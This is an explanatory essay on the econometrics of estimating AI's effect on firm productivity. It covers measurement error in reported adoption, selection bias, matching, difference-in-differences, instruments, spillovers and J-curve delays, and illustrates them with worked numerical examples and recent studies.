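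The 32 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with what workers report. A survey that Allen cites found that 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. If they all worked for firms that correctly reported using AI, those firms would employ at least 41 per cent of workers. Some of the difference may arise because the two surveys cover different people. The rest suggests that many firms answer no even though some of their staff use AI, because the respondent either doesn't know about it or doesn't think occasional use by a few people counts.

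### How wrong answers shrink an estimated effect

Suppose that a technology raises every user's productivity by the same percentage, and that wrong answers have nothing to do with how productive a firm is. The firms that answer yes include some non-users, and the firms that answer no include some users. Average productivity in each group is then

baseline + true effect × share of the group that really uses the technology

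Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the baseline and leaves

estimated effect = true effect × (share of real users among "yes" firms − share of real users among "no" firms)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms use the technology, but when asked whether they use it, 30 per cent of the users answer no and 5 per cent of the non-users answer yes.

| | Answer yes | Answer no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
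| Users | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Non-users | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Real users make up 77.8 per cent of the firms that answer yes (140 out of 180) and 7.3 per cent of those that answer no (60 out of 820). The difference is 70.5 percentage points, so a true effect of 5 per cent appears as about 3.5 per cent, a shrinkage economists call attenuation. The survey would still put adoption at 18 per cent, close to the true 20. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out in the total, so a survey can measure adoption well and still underestimate the technology's effect.

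The shrinkage is worse when few firms have adopted the technology. If only 50 of the 1,000 firms used it and the error rates were the same, most of the firms answering "yes" would not be users, and the 5 per cent effect would appear as about 2 per cent. As adoption spread from 5 to 20 per cent of firms, the estimate would rise from 2 to 3.5 per cent even though the technology had become no more useful. An economist could easily mistake this rise for a delayed effect of the technology.

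### Why following the same firms can make it worse

Researchers can avoid comparing unlike firms by comparing each firm with itself before and after adoption. However, Griliches and Hausman (1986), in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, showed that this can greatly increase the bias from recording errors. Most differences between firms persist from one year to the next, so subtracting last year's figure from this year's removes most of the real information. Random errors don't cancel out like this, because they are different each year.

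The effect is easiest to calculate for a graded measure, such as hours of AI use per employee. Its reliability is the share of its variation that is real, and an ordinary estimate shrinks in proportion to it. If errors in different years are unrelated, then

reliability of changes = r(1 − ρ) / [r(1 − ρ) + (1 − r)]

where r is the reliability of the yearly levels and ρ is the correlation between true use in one year and the next. With r = 0.8 and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or about 0.29. Comparing firms with each other would recover 80 per cent of the true effect, and comparing each firm with itself a year earlier would recover only 29 per cent.

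Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. Suppose another 50 of the 1,000 firms in the example adopt the technology the next year, and every firm answers again with the same chance of a mistake. About 111 firms will switch from no to yes, but only about 33 will be new adopters. The others will be long-standing users who wrongly answered no the first time and non-users who wrongly answered yes the second time. Compared with firms that answered no twice, the firms that switched will show a gain of about 1.4 per cent instead of 5.

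Published AI surveys suggest that measured changes in use can be noisy. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reports that in a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 to 37 per cent between June and September 2025. It seems unlikely that a fifth of users really stopped within three months.

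These calculations assume that errors are independent from year to year. If a firm instead misunderstands the question the same way every year, its error cancels out when the economist subtracts one year from another. If errors in the hours-of-use example were as persistent as true use, the reliability of changes would be 0.8, the same as in levels. An evaluator should therefore find out why firms give wrong answers before deciding which comparison to trust.

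### Corrections and what they assume

One remedy is to use a second measure of adoption as an instrument for the first, which means using only the part of the first measure that the second one predicts. A researcher might do this with survey answers and payment records. (Economists also use instruments to deal with selection, but those have to meet a different requirement.) If the mistakes in the two measures are unrelated, the method removes the shrinkage for a graded measure such as hours of use. For a yes-or-no measure it overcorrects, because the error then depends on the truth: the only possible mistake about a user is to record it as a non-user, and vice versa. In the example, the result would be

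5 / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 7.7 per cent

The ordinary estimate of 3.5 per cent is too low, the instrumented one is too high, and the true effect lies between them. This holds only if the two measures are independent. Annual reports and earnings calls probably aren't, since the same managers decide what to say in both.

A more direct remedy is to check a sample of the answers against usage logs. If the check finds the error rates in the example, the economist can divide 3.5 per cent by 0.705 and get back to 5. This works only if the firms that allow the check make mistakes at the same rates as those that don't, which is doubtful if firms with good records also answer surveys more carefully. The logs must also cover every AI product the firms use, because with logs from only one supplier, correct answers from its competitors' customers would be counted as mistakes.

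Comparing firms over longer periods also helps, because real differences in use have more time to build up while random errors stay the same size. If the correlation in true use falls from 0.9 after one year to 0.59 after five, the reliability of the change rises from 0.29 to 0.62. Griliches and Hausman pointed out that errors shrink short-period and long-period estimates by different amounts, and that economists can use the difference to work out the size of the errors and the true effect. Their method assumes that the effect is the same over both periods, which it won't be if the technology takes time to raise productivity. Data on generative AI also cover only a short period. The Census Bureau only began asking about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023, and it changed the question just over two years later.

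If none of these is possible, the economist can still calculate bounds. For example, she might be confident that at most 40 per cent of users answer no and at most 8 per cent of non-users answer yes. If 18 per cent of firms answer yes and the estimated effect is 3.5 per cent, the true effect must then be between 3.5 and about 6.4 per cent. This range is wide, but it depends on weaker assumptions than a single corrected figure would. It still assumes that mistakes are unrelated to a firm's performance.

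### Errors that depend on success, and wrong dates

That assumption matters because errors related to firms' performance can make a technology appear to affect productivity when it doesn't. Suppose a technology has no effect, and half of all firms have had a good year that raised their productivity by 10 per cent. Users make up 20 per cent of both groups, and 30 per cent of them answer no when asked whether they use the technology. But managers of successful firms like to present themselves as innovators, so 15 per cent of the non-users among them answer yes, compared with 5 per cent of other non-users. Successful firms then make up 59 per cent of those that answer yes and 47 per cent of those that answer no, and the technology appears to raise productivity by about 1.2 per cent.

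Some measures of AI adoption depend partly on a firm's growth or performance. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, classes a firm as an adopter in any period in which it has at least one AI-related posting. If 1 in 100 postings mentions AI regardless of who posts it, a firm with 10 postings has about a 10 per cent chance of counting as an adopter and a firm with 100 postings has a 63 per cent chance. Growing firms hire more, so they will look like adopters more often. The share of postings that mention AI, which Indeed Hiring Lab also calculates, avoids this particular problem. The scoring of annual reports has a similar weakness, because its top score requires AI to be central to the company's financial performance, which is close to what a productivity study is trying to explain.

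The bias can also go the other way. A struggling company may talk about AI to reassure investors, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

A wrong adoption date causes different problems. Suppose a firm's staff start using AI on personal accounts at the start of 2023 and its productivity immediately rises by 5 per cent, but the firm doesn't buy a company-wide subscription until the start of 2024. A researcher who treats the purchase as adoption and compares the two years before it with the two years after will find a gain of only 2.5 per cent, because half of the "before" period already includes the benefit. Productivity will also appear to have risen before adoption, which looks like selection, where a firm buys AI because it is already doing well.

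If the recorded date is too early, for example because the firm announced a project long before anyone used it, an immediate gain will look delayed. If some firms' dates are too early and others' are too late, average productivity will appear to rise gradually even if each firm's productivity jumped as soon as it adopted the technology. The change in the Census question could produce wrong dates for many firms at once. For example, a company that had used AI only for marketing since 2023 would appear to have adopted it in November 2025.

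## Separating the effect of adoption from the kind of firm that adopts

Suppose an economist has measured productivity well, knows exactly which firms use a technology, and finds that they are 10 per cent more productive than the rest. She still can't conclude that the technology caused the difference, because those firms may have been ahead before they adopted it. Two studies from 1997 show how much such selection can mislead.

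Doms, Dunne and Troske (1997), in *Workers, Wages, and Technology*, studied American plants that used automation such as programmable controllers. The most automated plants had better-educated workers and paid higher wages, but they had employed more skilled people all along. When the economists followed plants over time, adoption had little to do with changes in skill, so there was little sign that automation had raised the demand for it. A later plant study by Troske and others also found little connection between adoption and skill. However, plants that adopted engineering and design technologies grew faster between 1987 and 1997, so following plants over time doesn't make every association disappear.

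The other warning concerns wages. American workers who used computers earned more than those who didn't, and DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, found a very similar gap in three large German surveys. The same calculation also produced large wage gaps for people who used calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils at work, and even for people who worked sitting down. The pencil gap presumably arises because people in better-paid jobs are more likely to sit at a desk and write, not because employers pay more for skill with a pencil.

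Pencil use serves here as a placebo. It has no plausible effect on wages, but pencil users differ from other workers in much the same way as computer users do. If a method finds that pencils raise wages, it is picking up selection, and its estimate for computers is suspect too. Computers may still have raised wages, since the wage gap between computer users and other workers could reflect both selection and a real return. Subtracting the pencil users' wage gap from the computer users' gap would isolate that return only if selection were equally strong for both. Spitz-Oener (2007) writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that the pencil result effectively halted research on computers and wages, and she reopened the question with a later wave of the same survey.

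ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have raised a firm's productivity in 2021, and data from before its release can serve as a placebo test. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that a Danish firm with twice the productivity of another was 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage its staff to use chatbots. The company accounts it uses end in 2022, so almost all of that difference in productivity must predate the chatbots.

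### Controls and matching

The simplest remedy is to compare adopters with non-adopters that have similar characteristics, such as size, industry and profits. An economist can add these characteristics to a regression as controls, or pair each adopter with a similar non-adopter.

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, studied 13,331 listed firms around the world between 2010 and 2025. They dated each firm's adoption from its earnings calls, using a language model to separate statements that the firm was deploying AI from general talk about AI. Adopters were much larger than other firms and had been growing faster. Rice and Guerrini therefore used propensity-score matching, estimating each firm's probability of adopting from its earlier characteristics and pairing adopters with non-adopters that had nearly the same probability.

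In a March 2026 version of the study, the unmatched comparison showed almost no effect on employment growth (−0.2 percentage points a year, well within the margin of error). After matching, adopters' employment grew 1.1 points a year more slowly than that of similar firms. Selection had hidden this slowdown because adopters were already growing faster before they adopted.

Matching works only if the economist has measured every difference that affects both adoption and the outcome. Rice and Guerrini's paired firms look alike, but economists can check this only for the characteristics in their data, which usually don't include management quality. Firms without a close match also drop out. In Rice and Guerrini's June 2026 version, the main comparison included 1,296 of the 2,756 adopters that had talked about deploying AI in at least two consecutive quarters. The estimate therefore describes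 fewer than half of the adopters and quite possibly leaves out the most enthusiastic ones.

Adding a control can make an estimate worse if AI affects the thing being controlled for. If AI changes which tasks people do, for example, comparing only people with the same tasks removes part of AI's effect. For this reason, Humlum and Vestergaard measured workers' characteristics in 2022 and left workers' mix of tasks out of the main comparison of how much they benefited from chatbots.

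### Comparing each firm with its own past

Firm fixed effects control for any difference between firms that stays the same over time, whether or not anyone has measured it. The regression gives each firm its own baseline, so the estimate uses only changes within firms. Suppose an adopter's productivity rises from 110 to 113 while a non-adopter's rises from 100 to 102. Afterwards the gap between them is 11, but the adopter gained 3 and the non-adopter 2, so the estimated effect is 1. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

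The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the technology, adopters' productivity would have changed by as much as other firms' did. If the adopter in the example had already been gaining 3 points a year, even the 1-point estimate would be spurious.

An event study tests for this by estimating the gap between adopters and other firms separately for each period before and after adoption. If the gap was already widening beforehand, the comparison is in trouble. In Rice and Guerrini's June version, employment growth in adopters and their matched pairs looked much the same over the six quarters before adoption, and fell behind by about a point within a year of it. (In the March version, the matched firms failed this test. The economists attributed the failure to noise in one quarter.)

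Passing the test is reassuring but not conclusive. Each of the June estimates for the quarters before adoption has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the test could easily miss a gap of half a point, which is large compared with an effect of about one point. An event study also can't detect something that happens at the same time as adoption. If orders fall and a company responds with a cost-cutting plan that includes AI, its employment will look normal until the quarter it adopts and then drop. Rice and Guerrini accept that unobserved restructuring plans could explain their result. Wrongly recorded adoption dates can also distort the test.

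### When firms adopt in different years

For many years, economists estimated effects like these with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which includes a fixed effect for each firm, a fixed effect for each period, and a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when a firm adopts. This regression works well when all adopters start on the same date. It can give wrong estimates when they start on different dates and the effect grows over time, as economists expect of a general-purpose technology.

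Three hypothetical firms would each have a productivity of 100 without the technology. Adoption raises productivity by 2 points in the first year, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. One firm adopts at the start of year 2, another at the start of year 4, and the third never does.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 |
| Late adopter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 102 |
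| Never adopts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The adopters have four years of use in total, with gains of 2, 4, 6 and 2, which average 3.5. But the regression estimates a gain of 2.2.

The error comes from year 4, when the late adopter gains 2 points. Comparing it with the firm that never adopts correctly gives an effect of 2 points. But the regression also compares it with the early adopter. The early adopter's adoption variable is 1 in both years 3 and 4, so the regression treats that firm as unchanged. Its productivity also rises by 2 points in year 4, because its gain from adoption is still growing, so this comparison gives an effect of zero.

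The final estimate is a weighted sum of the four gains:

(0.3 × 2) + (0.3 × 4) − (0.1 × 6) + (0.5 × 2) = 2.2

The largest gain in the table has a negative weight, so a larger gain for the early adopter in its third year lowers the estimated effect of the technology. If the early adopter had gained 28 points that year, the regression would have estimated an effect of zero. Without the firm that never adopts, the original estimate falls from 2.2 to 1.0, because the only comparison left in year 4 is the faulty one. This is a concern for AI because firms that don't use it are becoming harder to find.

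Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group of firms that adopted at the same time, in each later period. They compare each group only with firms that haven't adopted, then average the effects. In the example, the estimated gains are 2, 4 and 6 for the early adopter and 2 for the late adopter, which gives the correct average of 3.5. Sun and Abraham (2021), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, use a similar method for event studies, averaging across groups separately for each year relative to adoption. The first-year average would use both adopters, but the second- and third-year averages would use only the early one. If early adopters are unusually good at using the technology, the average effect will seem to grow over time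 even if no firm's effect does.

These methods correct the calculation but not the selection problem, because they still use firms that haven't adopted to estimate what would have happened to adopters without adoption. In Rice and Guerrini's study, the correction made only a modest difference. It reduced the estimated fall in employment growth from 1.4 to about 1 percentage point a year in the June version, and raised it from 1.1 to 1.3 in the March version. Their matched samples contain a non-adopter for every adopter, which probably limits the bias from faulty comparisons.

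### Instrumental variables

Another approach uses an instrument, which for this purpose must be something that pushes some firms to adopt but has no other connection with their productivity. Suppose 30 per cent of firms near a university with a strong AI department adopt AI, compared with 20 per cent of firms elsewhere, and that average productivity is 0.5 per cent higher near the university. If location matters only through adoption, the extra 10 per cent of firms must account for the whole difference:

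0.5 / (0.30 − 0.20) = 5 per cent

That figure is the average effect on firms that adopt AI only because they are near the university. Economists call it a local average treatment effect. This interpretation also assumes that being nearby doesn't discourage any firm from adopting. The figure leaves out firms that would have adopted anywhere, which may well be the ones that gain most. Two good instruments can therefore give different estimates for the same technology, because they lead different firms to adopt it.

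The condition that location has no other influence is hard to defend and impossible to test directly. Suppose the university also supplies better graduates, who raise every nearby firm's productivity by 0.3 per cent. The difference in productivity becomes 0.8 per cent, and the estimated effect of AI rises from 5 to 8 per cent because dividing by 0.10 multiplies the error by ten. A placebo test can sometimes reveal such an influence. If productivity was growing faster at firms near the university before AI was available, location must affect productivity in some other way.

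Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used an instrument of this kind, based on firms' proximity to AI talent at universities. According to Rice and Guerrini's summary, firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by introducing new products, but showed no gain in sales per worker or revenue productivity. The instrument, like the study's CV-based measure of AI investment, probably works better for firms that build AI than for firms that buy it.

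Humlum and Vestergaard did something similar to check their findings on individual workers. They used only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, because workers don't choose those policies. This accounts for ambitious workers being keener on chatbots, but it doesn't help if the employers that encourage chatbots are also changing pay or workloads in other ways.

### Three estimates for AI

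Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked about 25,000 responses, collected from 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, to official monthly records of pay and hours. They then used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, even for daily users, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 2 per cent two years after the release.

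This result is precise, but it covers only pay and hours. The study couldn't estimate an effect on productivity, because its company accounts stop in 2022 and a more productive worker doesn't necessarily earn more. Its comparison of workplaces is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares more chatbot use with less. At workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training, 41 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work, against 76 per cent where the employer encouraged use but did nothing else.

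Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* that adoption has a positive effect on labour productivity in European firms. Rice and Guerrini put the effect at about 4 per cent, without giving a margin of error, and say it comes from capital deepening, not job losses. Capital deepening means more equipment or software per worker, so the 4 per cent doesn't imply any gain in TFP.

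Rice and Guerrini's own results come from the matched event study described above. The table gives their June estimates in percentage points of annual growth, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from their standard errors. "Before" and "after" refer to ChatGPT's release.

| Growth in | All years | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1.0 (−1.5 to −0.4) | −0.3 (−1.2 to 0.5) | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.1) |
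| Revenue | −1.1 (−2.1 to −0.2) | −1.8 (−3.1 to −0.4) | 0.7 (−0.9 to 2.4) |
| Revenue per employee | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) | 1.6 (−0.1 to 3.3) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret this as an early cost of adoption, followed by labour substitution and the first signs of productivity gains. The evidence for a change in employment is thin. The estimate is statistically significant after ChatGPT and not before, but the two estimates differ by less than half a point, and each has a margin of error larger than that. The turnaround in revenue per employee is bigger and more interesting, but part of it may come from comparing different firms, since the earliest adopters appear only in the "before" column and the latest only in the "after" column. Higher interest rates and cost-cutting at technology companies after 2022 may also explain some of the changes, although adopters' employment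 growth still fell when Rice and Guerrini left out American technology firms.

The productivity result also depends on how the economists build the sample. For firms that mentioned deploying AI in consecutive quarters, the March version estimated the effect on growth in revenue per employee at +1.6 points a year, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The June version, using a similar regression on differently matched firms, estimated it at −0.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall in employment growth appeared in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than any claim about productivity.

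The three studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because they measure different things. A firm could raise output per worker by 4 per cent while its employees' pay and hours stayed the same. Even on employment, a fall of about 1 point a year would add up to roughly 2 per cent after two years, which is at the edge of what the Danish study excludes. Many Danish workplaces had encouraged chatbots for less than two years. The technologies also differ, since the Danish study covers chatbots, while many of the listed firms adopted earlier kinds of AI that needed custom engineering.

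### Gains and losses outside the comparison

All of these designs estimate a difference between adopters and other firms, and assume that adoption does not affect the other firms. That assumption usually fails when the firms compete. Suppose two firms each have annual sales of 100, and one uses AI to target its advertising better and takes 3 of the other's sales. The adopter's sales rise by 3 per cent and its rival's fall by 3 per cent, so the estimated effect is 6 per cent, even though the industry's total sales have not changed.

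Comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss gains that reach customers. If an adopter becomes more efficient and cuts its prices, its rivals may have to match them. Revenue per employee then falls at the adopter and its rivals alike, so the difference between them may not change and the study may find no effect, even though customers are paying less.

Adoption can also burden firms and workers that don't adopt. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 per cent told Humlum and Vestergaard that chatbots had given them new work, largely monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A comparison of teachers who use chatbots with those who don't would miss any extra work that chatbots create equally for both groups. If chatbots create more extra work for the non-users, the comparison would make them look more useful than they are.

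In Denmark, employment of people early in their careers fell in occupations exposed to AI, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that the firms adopting chatbots aren't driving the decline. That seems right, but AI could still have contributed to it. If adopters and non-adopters alike hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, employment would have fallen similarly at both.

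Economists can capture some of these effects by comparing industries or regions in which different shares of firms have adopted, since sales that move between firms in the same industry don't change its total. But there are far fewer industries than firms, so the estimates are less precise. Industries that adopt early also differ from those that adopt late, so selection can still bias the comparison.

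## Telling a delayed effect from no effect

A careful comparison of adopters with other firms may find no gain in productivity because it ends too early. In its first few years, a technology that raises productivity only after a delay looks much like one that never does. To tell them apart, an economist needs to know why the gain would be delayed and what should be visible in the meantime.

### Why electricity took forty years

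Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. Yet David argues in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had little effect on productivity growth in American manufacturing until the early 1920s, when electric motors supplied just over half of factories' mechanical power.

Part of the delay was reasonable, because an owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to scrap them. Electric factories therefore appeared first in growing industries that needed new buildings anyway. Many owners who did electrify an old factory used a large motor to turn the existing shafts, and so missed the benefits of a new layout. Giving each machine its own motor also removed the need for heavy shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and repair one machine without stopping the others. TFP growth in American manufacturing was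 about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David calculated that growth in motor capacity could account for about half of the difference.

Electricity shows that a technology's effect on productivity can take a long time to appear. But it is poor evidence of how often such delayed effects do appear, because economists chose the example knowing that productivity eventually rose.

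David's forty-year delay also combines slow spread between factories with slow gains within each one. Suppose a technology eventually raises a firm's productivity by 4 per cent. If the gain is immediate but only another 5 per cent of firms adopt each year, the industry's productivity rises by about 0.2 per cent a year for 20 years. The industry's figures look the same if every firm adopts on the first day but the gain builds evenly over 20 years. Firm-level records can distinguish the two cases, because productivity jumps at adoption in the first and climbs gradually afterwards in the second. Slow spread can therefore explain why a gain is missing from national statistics, but not why it is missing from a sample of adopters.

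An industry's average productivity can also rise because its least productive firms close. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, collected records of French cotton-spinning mills from the early nineteenth century. Mechanised spinning moved workers from their homes into factories, and nobody yet knew how best to run one. Productivity in the early mills was low on average and varied enormously. It grew over the following decades largely because the least productive mills disappeared. Metalworking and paper-making also got new machinery in this period, but they already had factories or mills and didn't follow the same pattern. This suggests that the difficulty lay in reorganising work rather than in the new machines. An economist who studied only the surviving cotton mills would greatly overestimate how productive a typical adopter could expect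 to be.

### How unrecorded investment produces a J-curve

Firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it, and their accounts treat most of the payment as an ordinary running cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out what this does to measured TFP. They treat redesigned processes, trained staff and the like as intangible capital that the firm makes for itself. Making this capital is a form of output, and using it later is a form of input. In simplified form:

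Q + U = A × f(K, L, S)

Q is the output that the accounts record, U is the value of the year's intangible investment, and S is the stock of intangible capital in use. As before, K is ordinary capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology.

The true rise in output over a year is ΔQ + ΔU. Some of it comes from extra capital and labour, some from extra intangible capital, and the rest is true TFP growth. Conventional growth accounting leaves out both U and S. If its weights for ordinary capital and labour are right, then

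measured TFP growth − true TFP growth ≈ (c × ΔS − ΔU) / Q

where c is the amount that one unit of intangible capital adds to output in a year. When firms begin to reorganise, U rises while S is still small, so measured growth is too low. When they finish, U falls and the new capital comes into use, so measured growth is too high.

The working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), also corrects the weight on ordinary capital. With that correction, the error disappears once investment and capital of every kind grow at the same rate. The missing output and the missing input then cancel out, even if firms still spend heavily on intangibles.

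Suppose a firm with an output of 100 a year diverts 5 per cent of its work to redesigning its processes for two years, then produces 4 per cent more than it did originally. Its staff and equipment don't change. The redesign costs 10 in total. If capital costs the firm 10 per cent a year, the redesign counts as 1 unit of input added to the original 100, so corrected TFP from year 3 is 104/101, or about 3 per cent above the starting level.

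| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 95 | 95 | 104 | 104 |
| Redesign work, at cost | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Intangible capital in use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 95 | 95 | 104 | 104 |
| Corrected TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 103 | 103 |
| Measured TFP growth | | −5% | 0% | +9.5% | 0% |
| Corrected TFP growth | | 0% | 0% | +3% | 0% |

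An economist who stopped after year 2 would report a 5 per cent loss, although the firm was as efficient as before. One who compared year 3 with year 2 would report a gain about three times too large. The firm doesn't make up the 10 of lost output until the middle of year 5, even ignoring interest.

But suppose the redesign fails, and recorded output only returns to 100 in year 3. Both series would have looked the same in years 1 and 2. The correction values the redesign at what it cost, which is right only if the firm spent its money well, and during the dip nobody yet knows whether it did.

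### The correction for the United States

National accounts don't record most of U, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets cost, the difference may reflect assets that its accounts leave out. In the 2018 version, each dollar of a listed company's total recorded assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, but each dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with two to three. The economists had no similar company data for computers, so they used a figure of 10 in their main calculations, based on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang in which a dollar of computer capital was associated with about 12 dollars of market value, give or take 8.

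In the published article, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017, once they allow for intangibles linked to computer hardware and software. Most of the gap comes from software. The size of such a correction depends on how much firms spend on an asset, how much hidden investment accompanies each dollar, and whether spending is growing faster than the stock it adds to. Firms spend heavily on R&D, with a fair amount of hidden investment alongside it, but they have done so at a steady pace for decades, so the estimated correction for R&D was almost zero in 2018. Software spending was still growing quickly. Hardware spending had slowed so much that measured TFP growth was about 0.2 percentage points too high in 2016 as a result.

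The 15.9 per cent is a rough estimate, since the 2018 version put the gap at 22 per cent for the same date. A company's shares can also be worth more than its assets because it faces little competition, and the method would count that extra value as hidden capital.

Even a large correction to the level of TFP needn't explain a period of slow growth. In the 2018 calculations, it made the American slowdown look worse:

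| Annual TFP growth | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Corrected for intangibles | 2.53% | 0.85% | 1.68 points |

Firms were building unrecorded capital both before and after 2004, and correcting for it added more to growth in the earlier period. The correction assumes that each dollar of software or hardware came with the same amount of unrecorded investment throughout. If it came with more after 2004, the corrected slowdown would be smaller, but that claim would need evidence.

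### Longer comparisons and larger effects

Data on individual firms give more direct evidence of delay. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared growth in computer capital with growth in output and productivity at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, so they did not raise TFP. Over five to seven years, their estimated contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms had followed their computer purchases with slow and expensive changes to the way they worked.

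Random recording errors could produce the same pattern, because they shrink estimates more over short periods than over long ones. In the earlier example of AI hours, an immediate and unchanging effect of 5 per cent would appear as 1.4 per cent in one-year comparisons and 3.1 per cent in five-year ones, so the estimate would more than double without any delay in the effect. Errors would have to be considerably worse than in that example to produce a fivefold rise, but records of computer capital in the 1980s were not good.

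Even if random errors explain the whole rise in the estimated effect over longer periods, computers still had an effect, one that began immediately and is at least as large as the longest comparison suggests. Selection is a more serious problem for the claim that the effect is real. If well-run firms buy more computers every year and also improve faster every year for other reasons, the connection may be hidden by noise over one year but obvious over seven.

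To separate delay from recording error, an economist can hold the length of the comparison fixed and change its starting date. Take firms that installed a technology in 2021 and have used it to the same extent ever since. If the effect was immediate, their output jumped in 2021, and they should grow no faster than similar firms between 2023 and 2024. If it was delayed, they should still be pulling ahead. Random errors in recorded use would shrink this later advantage but wouldn't create it. (Adoption dates that are systematically too early would, so the economist needs reliable dates.)

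Another check is to look at an outcome that should respond quickly. Suppose a firm buys software that prepares invoices. The time a clerk spends on each invoice should fall within weeks, even if the firm takes years to reorganise its accounts department. If the estimated effect on the firm's productivity doubles between one-year and five-year comparisons, and the estimated effect on invoice time doubles too, recording error is the likely reason. If the effect on invoice time stays the same while the productivity effect doubles, delay is much more plausible.

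### Losses in American factories

For AI, the most detailed evidence of a dip comes from a preliminary paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They worked with the Census Bureau to ask about AI in a survey of manufacturing plants, and analysed 2021 data from about 28,500 plants. The questions covered technologies such as machine vision and uses such as quality control and sales forecasting. About 23 per cent of plants used some AI, but none of it was the generative AI that spread after 2022.

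The economists combined the answers into an index of each plant's AI use. Plants that used more AI produced more, but after controls for size, industry and similar characteristics, the difference vanished and labour productivity hardly varied with AI use. Plants that used more AI also had more equipment, though, and after accounting for this, the economists found that TFP was 1.33 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation of AI use (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average).

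McElheran and colleagues also used an instrument, whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers didn't name it used slightly more AI, and the resulting estimate is a TFP loss of about 44 per cent per standard deviation, with a 95 per cent interval, calculated from the standard error, of 13 to 65 per cent. The estimate is a local average effect for marginal adopters, the roughly 3 per cent of plants that used AI heavily only because expertise wasn't an obstacle, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as a typical loss.

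There are reasons to doubt that number even for marginal adopters. The economists suggest that it differs from 1.33 per cent partly because the instrument removes the shrinkage caused by recording errors. To explain the whole difference, those errors would have to make up about 98 per cent of the variation in the AI index. A bigger concern is that the managers' answers shifted AI use by just 0.08 standard deviations, so the calculation multiplies any other difference between the two groups of plants by about twelve. Managers who complain of missing AI expertise have at least thought about AI, and they may run better plants for unrelated reasons.

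McElheran and colleagues tested for this in workshops making small custom orders and in single-plant firms, two groups where the answer didn't predict AI use. If the instrument is sound, the answer shouldn't predict productivity in these groups either, and they found no statistically significant relationship. But the margins of error were about 6 percentage points, wide enough to include the whole productivity difference of roughly 6 per cent found in the full sample.

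A separate comparison of about 55,000 manufacturing firms with their own past is easier to believe. It assumes that almost none of them used AI in 2012. By 2017, the TFP of a firm with one standard deviation more AI use had fallen by about 2 per cent relative to others. Lasting differences between firms can't explain this fall, but it would also appear if firms adopted AI because they were already in trouble.

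The economists then followed the firms to 2021. For each standard deviation of AI use in 2017, labour productivity grew 0.3 per cent more over the four years, revenue 0.5 per cent more and employment 0.8 per cent more. Among the youngest firms, labour productivity grew about 2 per cent more. These gains are the upward part of the J-curve, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the early losses. It covers only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues say that the gains are less well identified and probably look too favourable. The average gain in labour productivity, 0.3 per cent, is also far too small to make up for a 2 per cent loss in TFP, though the two measures differ.

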